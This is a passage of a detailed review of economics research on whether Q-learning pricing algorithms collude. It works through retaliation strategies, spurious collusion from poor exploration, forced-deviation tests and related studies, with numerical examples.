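By cutting its price, A earns 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 = 0.580 over the two affected rounds, compared with 0.658 if it had kept its price. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would produce the same prices and profits. But A and B's strategies are not an equilibrium, because B could undercut A in every round without A ever responding, and would then earn 0.3679 per round instead of 0.3375.

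The example proves that a price war followed by a recovery does not establish a collusive equilibrium. It is less convincing as a case of a price war without punishment, because B answers an undercut with a low price, and given B's strategy, A does best to keep its price high. So A has a reason not to undercut, but B does not. Forcing B to cut its price as well, or running a best-response check like the one Calvano and colleagues ran, would distinguish this example from a collusive equilibrium.

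Den Boer and colleagues also object to the averaging behind the famous graph. Calvano and colleagues report the spread of price changes, but Den Boer and colleagues think it could still hide pairs that behaved quite differently. They suggest defining a reward-punishment scheme formally and counting the sessions that meet the definition. They argue that the published evidence does not settle how often the 15-price agents collude, though they don't claim that collusion is rare.

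### What makes retaliation worth more than waiting

With only two prices, we can also work out exactly why a retaliating agent's table favours the low price. The values below are calculated from den Boer and colleagues' payoffs and do not appear in their paper. They apply when learning and exploration are over and the tables are accurate. Each value is a firm's total discounted profit if it makes the choice shown and then returns to its usual strategy.

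| Choice | Two win-stay, lose-shift players | Two grim-trigger players |
|---|---|---|
| Both prices high: stay high | 6.750 | 6.750 |
| Both prices high: undercut once | 6.672 | 4.603 |
| After the rival's undercut: charge low | 6.635 | 4.458 |
| After the rival's undercut: stay high one more round | 6.422 | 4.353 |
| Advantage of charging low | 0.214 | 0.105 |
| Part from current profit | 0.105 | 0.105 |
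| Part from later profit | 0.109 | 0 |

Take win-stay, lose-shift first. A firm that keeps its price high earns 0.3375 in every round, which is worth 0.3375 / 0.05 = 6.750. If it undercuts once, it earns 0.3679, then 0.2229 in the round when both charge the low price, and then 0.3375 per round again:

0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 + 0.95² × 6.750 = 6.672

Undercutting therefore loses 0.078, and a firm with an accurate table will not do it.

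If A has undercut B anyway, B faces the choice worked through earlier, between matching A's next low price and staying high for one more round:

Charge low: 0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.750 = 6.635

Stay high: 0.1180 + 0.95 × 6.635 = 6.422

As before, about half of the 0.214 difference is current profit, and the other half comes from getting back to high prices one round sooner.

If both firms play grim trigger and A cuts its price, A will charge the low price forever, whatever B does next. B's discounted profit is 0.2229 / 0.05 = 4.458 if it matches the low price immediately, and 0.1180 + 0.95 × 4.458 = 4.353 if it keeps its price high for one more round. B therefore gains from retaliating only through higher profit in the current round.

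Neither calculation includes any benefit to B from discouraging A from undercutting again. B's values take A's strategy as given, and in that strategy A never undercuts after a round in which both prices were high, whether or not B retaliates, so retaliation has no later undercuts to prevent. The omitted benefit could be large. An undercut by a win-stay, lose-shift rival costs B 0.328. If retaliating now prevented one such undercut ten rounds later, B would gain 0.95¹⁰ × 0.328, or about 0.197, which is almost as much as the whole advantage in the table.

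The deterrent is instead the gap in A's table between staying high and undercutting. This gap is 0.078 with win-stay, lose-shift and 2.147 with grim trigger, so grim trigger deters undercutting about 27 times as strongly. Yet a firm that carries out the grim trigger threat gains nothing from it beyond the current round. The strength of the deterrent is therefore separate from the later profit that retaliation brings the firm that retaliates.

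After undercutting, A faces the same choice as B, between the low and the high price against a rival that is about to charge the low one. For two win-stay, lose-shift players, the two options are worth 6.635 and 6.422 to A, exactly as they are to B. When B "punishes" and A "accepts its punishment", both are therefore choosing the best price against a rival that is about to charge low.

A's strategy can still change during training, so B's retaliation might teach A to stop undercutting. B's table would then record higher profits in the rounds after both firms charged the high price. But that improvement would raise the value of every action that leads back to high prices, and retaliation's value would not rise any further for having caused A's change.

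### Strategies in other small games

Win-stay, lose-shift also appears in other studies, but how often depends on the game and the training. In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues trained Q-learners on twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 1,000 pairs for each, and compared them with people playing the same games. In pricing terms, each player earns 25 if both charge the low price. If only one does, it earns 50 and the player it undercuts earns 12. If both charge the high price, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. The incentives in den Boer and colleagues' market fall between those in the versions with 40 and 48. The table shows what the agents learned in those two versions at a discount factor of 0.95.

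| Learned strategy | Payoff 40 | Payoff 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-low | 23.4% | 3.1% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18.4% | 9.9% |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the rival's last price) | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Always-high | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift (high only after both charged low) | 8.9% | 64.2% |
| Other | 17.5% | 9.7% |

The most common strategy in the last column is win-shift, lose-shift. Two agents that use it alternate between rounds of high and low prices. It is never an equilibrium, because the round after a high one is low anyway, so an agent loses nothing by undercutting in the high round.

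This makes it a cleaner example of a price war without punishment than den Boer and colleagues'. If one of these agents is forced to undercut in a high round, its rival charges the low price next, and then both return to the high price, just as they would have done without the cut. Comparing these rounds with the undisturbed path shows that the rival did not respond to the cut and that the cut made money. Without that comparison, the rounds after the cut would look like retaliation and recovery.

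Kasberger and colleagues suggest that the strategy starts with a coincidence. Both agents happen to try the high price after a low round at about the same time, earn more, and keep doing it. Undercutting would be profitable, but the agents may miss this because their estimate of its profit dates from an earlier stage of training. More exploration corrects such estimates and makes the strategy rarer, but the strategy persists even when agents price at random at least 5 percent of the time.

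More exploration also makes win-stay, lose-shift more common. It becomes the most frequent strategy in games with high payoffs and high discount factors once random choice alone takes an agent to each table entry about 100 times. The results in the table above use 20 such visits, while den Boer and colleagues' settings give about 100, which may be why they found win-stay, lose-shift so much more often.

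Grim trigger was almost absent, partly because of how Kasberger and colleagues classified agents. They counted an agent with a grim-trigger table as always-low unless its pair had ended up at high prices. Some of the always-low agents may therefore be grim-trigger players that had already switched to the low price.

Retaliation also changed when agents had no fixed training partner. Kasberger and colleagues kept the same learning rule but trained agents in groups of ten that changed partners after each game. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger. High prices also became much rarer, falling below 10 percent in all but the two most favourable games. The larger groups trained for longer, which might explain part of the change.

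People retaliate differently from the algorithms. Where cooperation was attractive, 83 to 95 percent of human strategies were tit-for-tat, grim trigger or close variants, and none were win-stay, lose-shift. People also cooperated more. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a payoff of 48, they chose the cooperative action 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the algorithms. When the algorithms explored much more, they cooperated slightly more than people in that game.

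Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, ranked algorithms and people differently in a market with six prices. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm, paying at most 4, and production costs nothing. Pairs of algorithms kept prices higher than pairs of people did. Werner's market is closer to price competition than Kasberger and colleagues' game, but neither result settles whether algorithms generally collude more than people. The studies agree more closely on strategy, since Werner's most successful algorithms also learned win-stay, lose-shift.

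In Werner's market, a firm has an even stronger immediate reason to answer a price cut than in den Boer and colleagues' market. If its rival cuts to 3 and stays there, a firm that stays at 4 sells nothing. It would earn 90 by matching the cut and 120 by going down to 2.

### What the proofs establish

Simulations show how often agents learn a strategy under particular settings, and two theoretical papers examine when agents can be proved to learn it. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Emilio Calvano, the first author of the 2020 article, proves that Q-learning can converge to win-stay, lose-shift. This result bears on den Boer and colleagues' doubts because it shows that a retaliating strategy can be a predictable outcome of the learning rule.

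The theorem relies on two favourable conditions, optimistic initial estimates and a single table shared by both players. With a shared table, both players' strategies change at the same moment, which removes one of the obstacles that den Boer and colleagues identified for agents that learn separately. We therefore cannot infer from the theorem how often two independent firms would end up with this strategy.

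In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) give each firm its own table and allow any number of firms and prices. The firms experiment until a deadline, then always choose the price with the highest entry. The paper gives two conditions under which all the firms charge a given high price for ever after the deadline. First, that price must have the highest entry both in the state at the deadline and in the state where all the firms have just charged it. Second, in the latter state, no other price may have an entry above the value of charging the high price for ever.

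In the two-price market, that value is 6.750. Against a win-stay, lose-shift rival, undercutting once is worth 6.672, so an accurate table meets the second condition. Against a rival that always charges the high price, undercutting in every round is worth 0.3679 / 0.05 = 7.358, so an accurate table fails it. But a table that wrongly values undercutting at 6.5 meets it in both cases. Chica and colleagues point out that their conditions concern what the firms have learned and do not require undercutting to be unprofitable in reality. Once the firms have settled on the high price, they never undercut again, so they never correct the mistake.

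Chica and colleagues also describe tables that lead to grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. Other tables lead to what they call naive collusion, in which prices stay high without any punishment and which is generally not an equilibrium. Chica and colleagues adopt a distinction from a 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues, who call collusion genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains it and spurious when the algorithms have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

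Spurious collusion can arise even when every table entry starts at zero. Chica and colleagues prove this with a case in which every firm happens to choose the same high price in every round of experimentation. No firm tries undercutting, so the entry for undercutting stays at zero while the entry for the high price grows. The probability of this sequence may be tiny, but it is positive, and the sequence leads to permanently high prices without any retaliation. The same argument works for the competitive price, so which of the two prices the firms end up charging can depend on chance during experimentation.

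## High prices without any threat: agents that never learn that undercutting pays

Chica and colleagues prove that an agent can keep its price high because it underestimates the payoff from undercutting, a mistake it never corrects because it never undercuts. Several groups of economists have found that ordinary training can produce this mistake, often in agents that no threat could restrain because they have no memory of past prices or give no weight to future profit.

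### Learning only about the price charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) compared two versions of the same algorithm in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes the market. Two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make, and each chooses among 100 prices from 0.01 to 10. Customers will pay up to 10 and all buy from the cheaper firm, but if the prices are equal, the firms share the customers. In a single round, the only equilibria are both firms charging 2.03 or both charging 2.13, the two lowest prices above cost. A monopolist would charge 10.

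The agents are Q-learners with a discount factor of zero, and they never price at random. Their entries start far above any profit they could earn, so any price an agent charges earns less than its entry. The entry falls, and the agent tries another price, which now has the highest entry. Computer scientists call this optimistic initialisation.

The first version, which Asker and colleagues call asynchronous, revises only the entry for the price it charged, like the Q-learners in the earlier experiments. The synchronous version also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and revises all its entries each round. Asker and colleagues found that synchronous learning can lead to competitive prices, while asynchronous learning can lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Adding some simple economic reasoning to the asynchronous agents changed the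 prices significantly.

The two versions differ only in what they learn about prices they did not charge. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment are also asynchronous, so their tables could contain the same kind of mistake. But in that experiment a forced undercut usually did lose money, so for most of those agents a low entry for undercutting was correct.

### Two agents whose estimates move together

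Banchio and Mantegazza show that the mistake can survive even when agents do explore at random. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. One of their examples is a market with two prices, 0.5 and 2, and no production costs. Total sales are 3 minus the lower price, which gives these profits:

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
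| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agents have no memory and a discount factor of zero. Each has only two entries, one for each price, and each entry is a running average of what that price has earned, weighted toward recent rounds. The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so an agent with accurate entries would always charge it.

The next table shows a price war between two such agents, round by round. The profits come from Banchio and Mantegazza, but the learning rate of 0.2 and the starting entries are invented for illustration. Both agents start out preferring the high price, and in round 1 agent A happens to try the low one.

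| Round | A's price | B's price | A's entries afterwards (high / low) | B's entries afterwards (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.000 / 0.950 | 1.000 / 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.5 (random) | 2 | 1.000 / 1.010 | 0.800 / 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 / 0.933 | 0.800 / 0.885 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.933 | 0.800 / 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.871 | 0.800 / 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.822 | 0.800 / 0.838 |
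| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.800 / 0.783 | 0.800 / 0.795 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.840 / 0.783 | 0.840 / 0.795 |

In round 1, A earns 1.25, which lifts its low entry just above its high one. B earns nothing, so its high entry drops below its low one. Both therefore charge the low price in round 2. B does not observe A's price and cuts its own only because the high price did badly in round 1, though the cut looks like retaliation.

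While both agents charge the low price, each earns 0.625, which pulls their low entries down. A returns to the high price in round 3, one round after the price war began, and earns nothing because B is still charging 0.5. By the end of round 6, both low entries have fallen below 0.8, and in round 7 both agents return to the high price. If nothing disturbs them, their high entries then climb back towards 1.

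The agents keep returning to the high price because they rarely learn what it earns when the rival charges the low price. In the example, each agent spends only one round in that situation. Its entry for the high price mostly reflects rounds when both prices were high, and its entry for the low price is pulled down by rounds when both were low. The agent is in effect comparing 1 with 0.625. The relevant comparisons are 1 with 1.25 when the rival's price is high, and 0 with 0.625 when it is low.

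More exploration can break the cycle. While both agents charge the low price, a random trial of the high price earns nothing and cuts the high price's entry by a fifth. Two trials would reduce an entry of 0.8 to 0.512. The low price's entry never falls below 0.625 while both agents charge the low price, so the agent would no longer have a reason to return to the high price. Synchronous updating has the same effect without random trials. If A had revised both entries every round, its high entry would have fallen to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 in rounds 2 to 4, and its low entry would have remained higher.

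Banchio and Mantegazza prove how much exploration is enough in a family of prisoner's dilemmas. Each of two players has $2 and decides whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Contributing corresponds to charging the high price, and keeping the money to undercutting. Lasting cooperation is possible only if the share of random choices stays below

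1 − √((2 − g) / g)

With g = 1.8, the limit is two-thirds. Researchers usually let agents choose at random 10 percent of the time or less, which is far below that limit. At 10 percent, Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas imply that agents in the cycle cooperate about 99 percent of the time. Some starting entries lead to permanent defection instead.

The proof treats learning as a smooth process in continuous time and assumes that both agents start with the same entries. If they start with different entries, the dynamics can become chaotic, but Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations still show phases of cooperation and defection, with similar averages over time.

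They argue that an observer couldn't distinguish these outcomes from those of firms that collude through punishment but cannot fully observe each other. That may be true of someone who sees only the prices in a running market, but a researcher who can freeze the agents can tell the difference. A frozen agent without memory charges the same price every round, so it doesn't respond when its rival is forced to cut. In the example above, B cuts its price only because it is still learning.

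Freezing does not settle the question for agents with memory, because their tables can prescribe a different price after each pair of past prices. These agents also keep separate entries for each state, so the two-entry example does not apply to them directly. But in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, some agents that remember the last round seem to make a related mistake. These agents alternate between high and low prices (win-shift, lose-shift, which is different from win-stay, lose-shift), and they too seem to start cooperating by coincidence and keep an outdated entry for undercutting.

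### Experiments that coincide, and experiments that are too rare

Agents can also make this mistake if they try new prices at the same time. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies bandit algorithms, which estimate the profit from each price without accounting for the rival's price. The version it studies, Upper Confidence Bound, adds a bonus to each price's average profit so far, and the bonus is larger for prices the agent has seldom tried. The agent charges the price with the highest total, so its own past results determine when it experiments. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, the study found that coordinated experiments keep prices above the competitive level.

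In an extreme case, two identical agents of this kind choose between prices of 0.5 and 2, start alike, break ties the same way and face no random variation in sales. They will always choose the same price at the same time. Each will earn 1 when both prices are high and 0.625 when both are low, so both will settle on the high price. Their averages are correct for the rounds they have played, but those rounds never include the profit of 1.25 from undercutting or 0 from being undercut. If sales varied randomly from firm to firm, the agents could start to choose different prices in the same round and might discover that undercutting pays.

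The Q-learners in the 2020 experiment are less exposed to this problem because each explores at its own random times. Spontaneous coupling, however, links the agents' estimates even when their random trials are independent.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, bring the argument closer to agents with memory by studying agents that use past market prices. The agents trade a storable good, and the main application is operating batteries. Although they are instructed only to maximise profit, they quickly reach decisions that look collusive. Abada and Lambin show that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than "excessive algorithmic sophistication". They also find that a regulator may be able to improve the outcome by intervening while the agents are still learning.

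If high prices come from poor learning, better learners should set lower prices. Abada makes this argument in the slides *Collusion by mistake*, claiming that more sophisticated algorithms can reduce seeming collusion. If an effective threat keeps prices high, there is no reason to expect better learners to lower them, since they would also learn that undercutting loses money.

### A reply from the authors of the 2020 experiment

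The four economists who ran the 2020 experiment replied to some of these studies in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). Chica and colleagues took from this paper their distinction between genuine collusion, where agents keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious collusion, where they do so by mistake. To tell the two apart, the four economists first look at markets where collusion cannot be an equilibrium, because the agents have no memory or care almost only about current profit, so high prices must be spurious. They then force agents to undercut and check whether rivals punish them.

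The reply uses a market like that of Asker and colleagues, in which firms sell identical products and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. A unit costs 1, customers pay up to 2, and firms choose among 15 prices. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each setting and compared two ways of exploring. Some agents sometimes chose prices at random, but did so less often over time. Their entries started at a neutral value, the average payoff against a rival that prices at random. The other agents started with optimistic entries and never priced at random.

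Without memory, the random explorers almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher. The agents with optimistic entries settled on much higher prices. When the researchers gave the agents a memory of the last round but had them put very little weight on future profits, the random explorers again priced competitively and the optimistic agents again did not.

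The random explorers charged higher prices as the discount factor rose, until they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. Forced-deviation tests showed punishment in this group, but not among optimistic agents that had no memory or a discount factor near zero.

The market with prices of 0.5 and 2 shows why the starting entries matter. A neutral start puts the high price's entry at 0.5, halfway between 1 and 0, and the low price's entry at about 0.94, halfway between 0.625 and 1.25. Both agents therefore begin with the low price. Its entry falls towards 0.625 but stays above 0.5, so only random exploration could lead them to the high price. If both entries start at 3 instead, the agents try both prices, and each entry falls towards what that price earns. If they often try the low price at the same time, its entry can fall below 1. The high price then has the higher entry, and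 without random exploration neither agent tries the low price again.

The reply answers one objection well. Spurious collusion in these studies depends on optimistic starting entries or limited random exploration. The 2020 agents had neutral starting entries and explored at random. Such agents learn to compete when they lack memory or patience, so a general inability to discover undercutting isn't enough to explain why patient agents with memory charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues add that even the synchronous agents of Asker and colleagues collude genuinely where that is feasible, although their design leads them to expect competitive behaviour from rivals. Those agents learn about every price in every round, so they can't simply have overlooked undercutting.

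The reply is less conclusive about individual pairs of patient agents. In the 15-price market, an agent with a one-round memory has 225 times as many table entries as one without memory, so the same amount of exploration gives it much less information about each entry. An exploration method that works for the small table could still leave mistakes in the large one. Kasberger and colleagues' results suggest that it can. The alternating strategy is never an equilibrium, yet it survived in their simulations even when agents kept pricing at random.

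The evidence of punishment also comes from the forced-deviation test. Den Boer and colleagues had shown that this test could produce a price war and a recovery in a pair of agents that was not in equilibrium. The reply also reports Epivent and Lambin's finding, which it calls puzzling, that the 2020 agents also punish rivals that raise their prices.

Under the definition of genuine collusion, an agent must refrain from undercutting because of what its rival would do next. The definition leaves open why the rival would do it, so a pair could meet it even if the rival's price cut were only the most profitable response to the prices it expected.

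### Traders that show both mechanisms

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both kinds of high profit in one simulated financial market. In their main set-up, two Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to buy or sell. A large order moves the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces both traders' profit on every unit. Trading cautiously is therefore like charging a high price, and trading aggressively is like undercutting.

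Two other groups also trade. Noise traders buy and sell at random, while what Dou and colleagues call information-insensitive investors respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total order from the two Q-learners and the noise traders, but can't tell who ordered what.

Each Q-learner's state consists of the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. The last two show how strongly the price responded to the value, which is a clue to how aggressively the traders ordered. Random orders make this clue less reliable. It is also weak when there are few information-insensitive investors, because informed traders must then hold back to protect what they know, and their orders are hard to infer from prices.

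When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the traders learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously as long as prices respond moderately to the asset's value, and aggressively after they respond strongly. This resembles the price wars in Green and Porter's theory. Dou and colleagues call this strategy collusion through "artificial intelligence".

When noise is high or there are few information-insensitive investors, profits still exceed the competitive level, but because of a mistake that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious order reliably earns 8, while an aggressive one earns 10 on average but can earn 30 more or 30 less by chance. With a learning rate of 0.2, one bad draw lowers the agent's estimate for the aggressive order from 10 to 4. The agent then prefers the cautious order and seldom tries the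 aggressive one again, so the estimate is rarely corrected. A good draw raises the estimate to 16, but the agent then keeps placing aggressive orders, and later results bring the estimate back down. Because bad luck has the more lasting effect, both agents come to avoid aggressive orders, and both earn more as a result. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

The two mechanisms respond differently when the market changes:

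| Change | Price-trigger strategies | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | more collusion | less collusion |
| Higher discount factor | more collusion | little effect |
| Fewer informed traders | more collusion | more collusion |

A researcher can therefore look for the cause without forcing a deviation, by changing the noise or the discount factor and measuring profits. In the 2020 experiment, profits fell as the discount factor fell over most of the range, which looks more like the price-trigger column. The comparison is only suggestive, because changing the discount factor also changed how fast those agents learned.

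Over-pruning also limits how far the 2023 reply generalises. Dou and colleagues' traders have memory, a discount factor of 0.95, neutral starting entries and random exploration, all features that the reply associates with genuine collusion. Through random choice alone, a trader visits each entry about 430 times on average, compared with about 20 in the 2020 experiment. Yet the traders still learn the wrong value for aggressive orders in noisy markets, and the reply's market had no such noise.

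How the price-trigger strategy develops also matters for whether it is punishment. According to Dou and colleagues, the traders first learn to trade aggressively, because this pays well against opponents that order at random. Prices then respond strongly to the asset's value. Later, the traders learn from occasional experiments that trading cautiously pays after a moderate price response. Once both do this, prices keep responding moderately. After a strong response, trading aggressively is still their best option, so they keep doing it.

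On this account, the traders were already trading aggressively before they learned caution, and they keep doing so where it remains the better choice. They do not develop the aggressive response to protect their cautious trading, but it can still deter the other trader because it makes deviating costly.

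## Tests with price rises, scripted rivals and unfamiliar partners

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, raised one trained agent's price and found that an aggressive price war followed, much as it does after a cut. If agents start price wars to discourage undercutting, a price rise should not set one off.

This is odd because a price rise lowers the profit of the agent that makes it and raises its rival's, so the rival has no reason to deter it. Suppose both agents in the standard market usually charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. If one charges 1.925 for a round, the demand formula gives it 0.262 and its rival 0.395. Yet the rival then cuts its price, and both earn less for several rounds.

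The finding also weakens an argument from the 2020 article. Calvano and colleagues found that a tiny forced price cut made both agents drop their prices much further. They said that this made sense as punishment and was hard to explain as prices simply returning to their usual level. But prices also drop far below that level after a price rise, when neither agent has undercut the other.

Epivent and Lambin report that agents can settle on outcomes that are worse for them than the Nash price, and then penalise departures from these outcomes. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, this happened when the available prices extended further below the Nash price, and the agents punished price increases towards it.

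Epivent and Lambin call this behaviour "admissible in equilibrium". An equilibrium strategy has to specify a price for every situation that could arise, but it does not have to respond to a price rise in a friendly way. For example, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium from every state, yet if one of two players using it charges the high price during a price war, the war lasts a round longer.

Threats can even hold prices below the Nash level. Suppose both firms charge 1.30 and earn 0.146 each. Either could earn 0.155 by raising its price to about 1.40. But if the rival then charged 1.20 for one round, the firm could earn at most 0.121 in that round, so it would gain 0.009 from the rise and lose 0.023 in discounted profit. The rival would need its own incentive to cut its price to 1.20, which a scheme like Abreu's could provide.

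According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, no documented case of human collusion includes price wars in response to price rises. The finding that the agents start such wars doesn't prove that their strategies aren't equilibria, but it makes the wars harder to explain by the motive that economists attribute to a cartel.

In the online appendix to their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues averaged the strategies of pairs of algorithms that had settled on a price of 1.78. They found that punishment was harshest after large price cuts, but that milder punishment also followed price rises.

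### Agents that punish themselves

Harrington had suggested that banning pricing programs that respond to a rival's past prices would be enough to prevent collusion in a market as simple as the 2020 one. Courthoud (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* by hiding the rival's price, so that each agent remembered only its own price from the last round. The agents chose from five prices, and the two products were much closer substitutes than in the 2020 market.

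Prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When Courthoud forced one agent to undercut, the other carried on as before because it could not detect the cut. The agent that had undercut then lowered its price further for a while before returning to its usual price. It earned more than usual in the round of the cut and less afterwards, a pattern Courthoud calls self-punishment.

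An invented example shows how such a rule can survive. Each unit costs 1 to make. In each round, one customer buys from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the sale if their prices are equal. The rival always charges 1.9. After charging 1.9, the agent charges 1.9 again, but after charging 1.5 it drops to 1.1, and after 1.1 it returns to 1.9. The discount factor is 0.95.

| What the agent does | Total discounted profit |
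|---|---|
| Charges 1.9 in every round | 9.00 |
| Cuts to 1.5 once, then follows its rule | 8.72 |
| Cuts to 1.5 in every round | 10.00 |

A single cut raises profit from 0.45 to 0.50, but the agent earns only 0.10 in the next round, when it charges 1.1. Its table therefore gives the cut a low value. To learn that undercutting is profitable, the agent would also have to try a different price in the round after the cut. Courthoud points out that this almost never happens late in training. An agent that prices at random 1 percent of the time has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in two given consecutive rounds.

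Courthoud argues that this behaviour meets Harrington's definition of collusion, because the strategy rewards the agent for keeping its price high and punishes it for departing from that price. That may be a correct reading of the definition, but neither agent is making the other keep its price high. Undercutting looks unprofitable to the agent because of the prices it sets itself afterwards. So when a forced price cut loses money in the standard test, some of the loss may come from the forced agent's own later prices rather than its rival's response.

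### Retesting 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a series of tests on the same 1,024 pairs of agents. They trained each pair in the 2020 market for two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds, and then switched off learning and exploration. The average collusion index was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

They first repeated the original test, and the price war appeared again. After a forced undercut, the other agent lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 1,006 pairs, both agents then returned to their earlier pricing, after 4.7 rounds on average.

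Next they forced one agent up to the monopoly price, 1.925. In 960 pairs the other agent lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered. This was more than ordinary adjustment, because the most profitable reply to a rival that stays at 1.925 is 1.66. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the response does not depend on whether the rival's price was cut or raised. Their average responses differ slightly, at about 1.47 after a cut and 1.51 after a rise. That fits the milder response to rises in the 2020 appendix, but the gap is only one step on the price grid.

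Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the trained agents with scripted rivals, including a grim-trigger player that began by cooperating. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) had undercut it, and those agents never cooperated again. Across nine different scripted rivals, the average collusion index was 0.155. Even against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, the index reached only 0.22. The researchers conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

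That conclusion is probably true, but the grim-trigger result is weak evidence about punishment. A frozen agent responds only to the last round's prices, so if it starts from the same prices against grim trigger and against a rival that never reacts, it makes the same first move against both. When it undercuts, the grim-trigger rival has not yet revealed its threat, and the frozen agent can't learn from what follows.

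The test's starting prices, 1.925 for both firms, also affect the result. An agent whose pair settled on 1.78 has rarely needed a good response to those prices. If it moves to 1.78, it may only be returning to its usual price, but under grim trigger this counts as an undercut. If it goes lower, it may be treating 1.925 as a departure from the usual price, as a genuine punisher might. Had both prices started at 1.78, this agent would have kept charging 1.78 for ever, leaving the scripted rival nothing to punish.

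Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also looked at how each agent's price depends on its rival's last price when its own last price was the usual one. They compared this with the most profitable one-round reply, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. They take this to mean that the agents' off-path behaviour is not based on best-response logic.

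But a plain trigger rule would also score low on this test. An agent that charges 1.78 if its rival charged 1.78, and one fixed low price otherwise, would have a rank correlation of about 0.12 with a curve that rises at every step. The low average correlation therefore counts against the idea that agents simply follow each other's prices up and down, but not against punishment. The wide spread between agents is more of a problem for the punishment explanation.

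### Why prices come back

The return to high prices had impressed economists because it looked like forgiveness after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a plainer explanation. Two frozen agents always choose the same prices in the same state, and there are only 225 states, so they must eventually settle into either a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every state led to the same constant prices or cycle, so these agents would have returned to it after any disturbance.

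To see how much of this comes from learning, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and forced a deviation in the same way.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Resting points per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the largest one | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

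Agents that had learned nothing returned to their old prices seven times out of ten, so a return alone is poor evidence of a strategy. Training does make the return faster and more reliable, and trained agents settle at a higher price.

The more ambitious claim is that a single resting point explains why cuts and rises set off the same price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that, with only one, the paths after a cut and after a rise "cannot differ". The paths must end in the same place, but they can take different routes there. A pair of algorithms could go straight back to its usual price after a rise, but pass through several rounds of low prices after a cut. The profit lost on the way back is what deters undercutting.

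Win-stay, lose-shift is another example. In the two-price market, two agents that play it return to high prices from all four states, so they also have a single resting point. Yet undercutting costs each of them 0.078, and neither could do better with another strategy. Grim trigger can also deter undercutting, but it has two resting points, one at high prices and one at low, so it would look more selective on this test. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same return from every state in 92 percent of their pairs and drew the opposite conclusion.

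Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ruled out the table format as the reason the agents had not learned a recognisable punishment, by writing two punishment rules into tables of the same size. One rule charged the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a cooperative price otherwise. Against a rival scripted to undercut for five rounds, it charged the Nash price for five rounds and then returned to the cooperative price. The other rule, a version of grim trigger, used its own last price as a record that it was already punishing, and never returned to the cooperative price.

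So a table can hold such rules, but that doesn't mean two learners are likely to arrive at them. Suppose both agents used the forgiving rule and one undercut by accident. The other would charge the Nash price in the next round, while the first returned to its cooperative price. The first would then punish the other for that, and they would alternate forever. Agents that explore would keep setting off these cycles. Calvano and colleagues had argued that a strategy can survive exploration only if it leads back to high prices, which the forgiving rule doesn't do.

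### New partners

An agent that has learned a general policy of punishing undercutters should be able to apply it in another market. Three research groups have tested this by pairing trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

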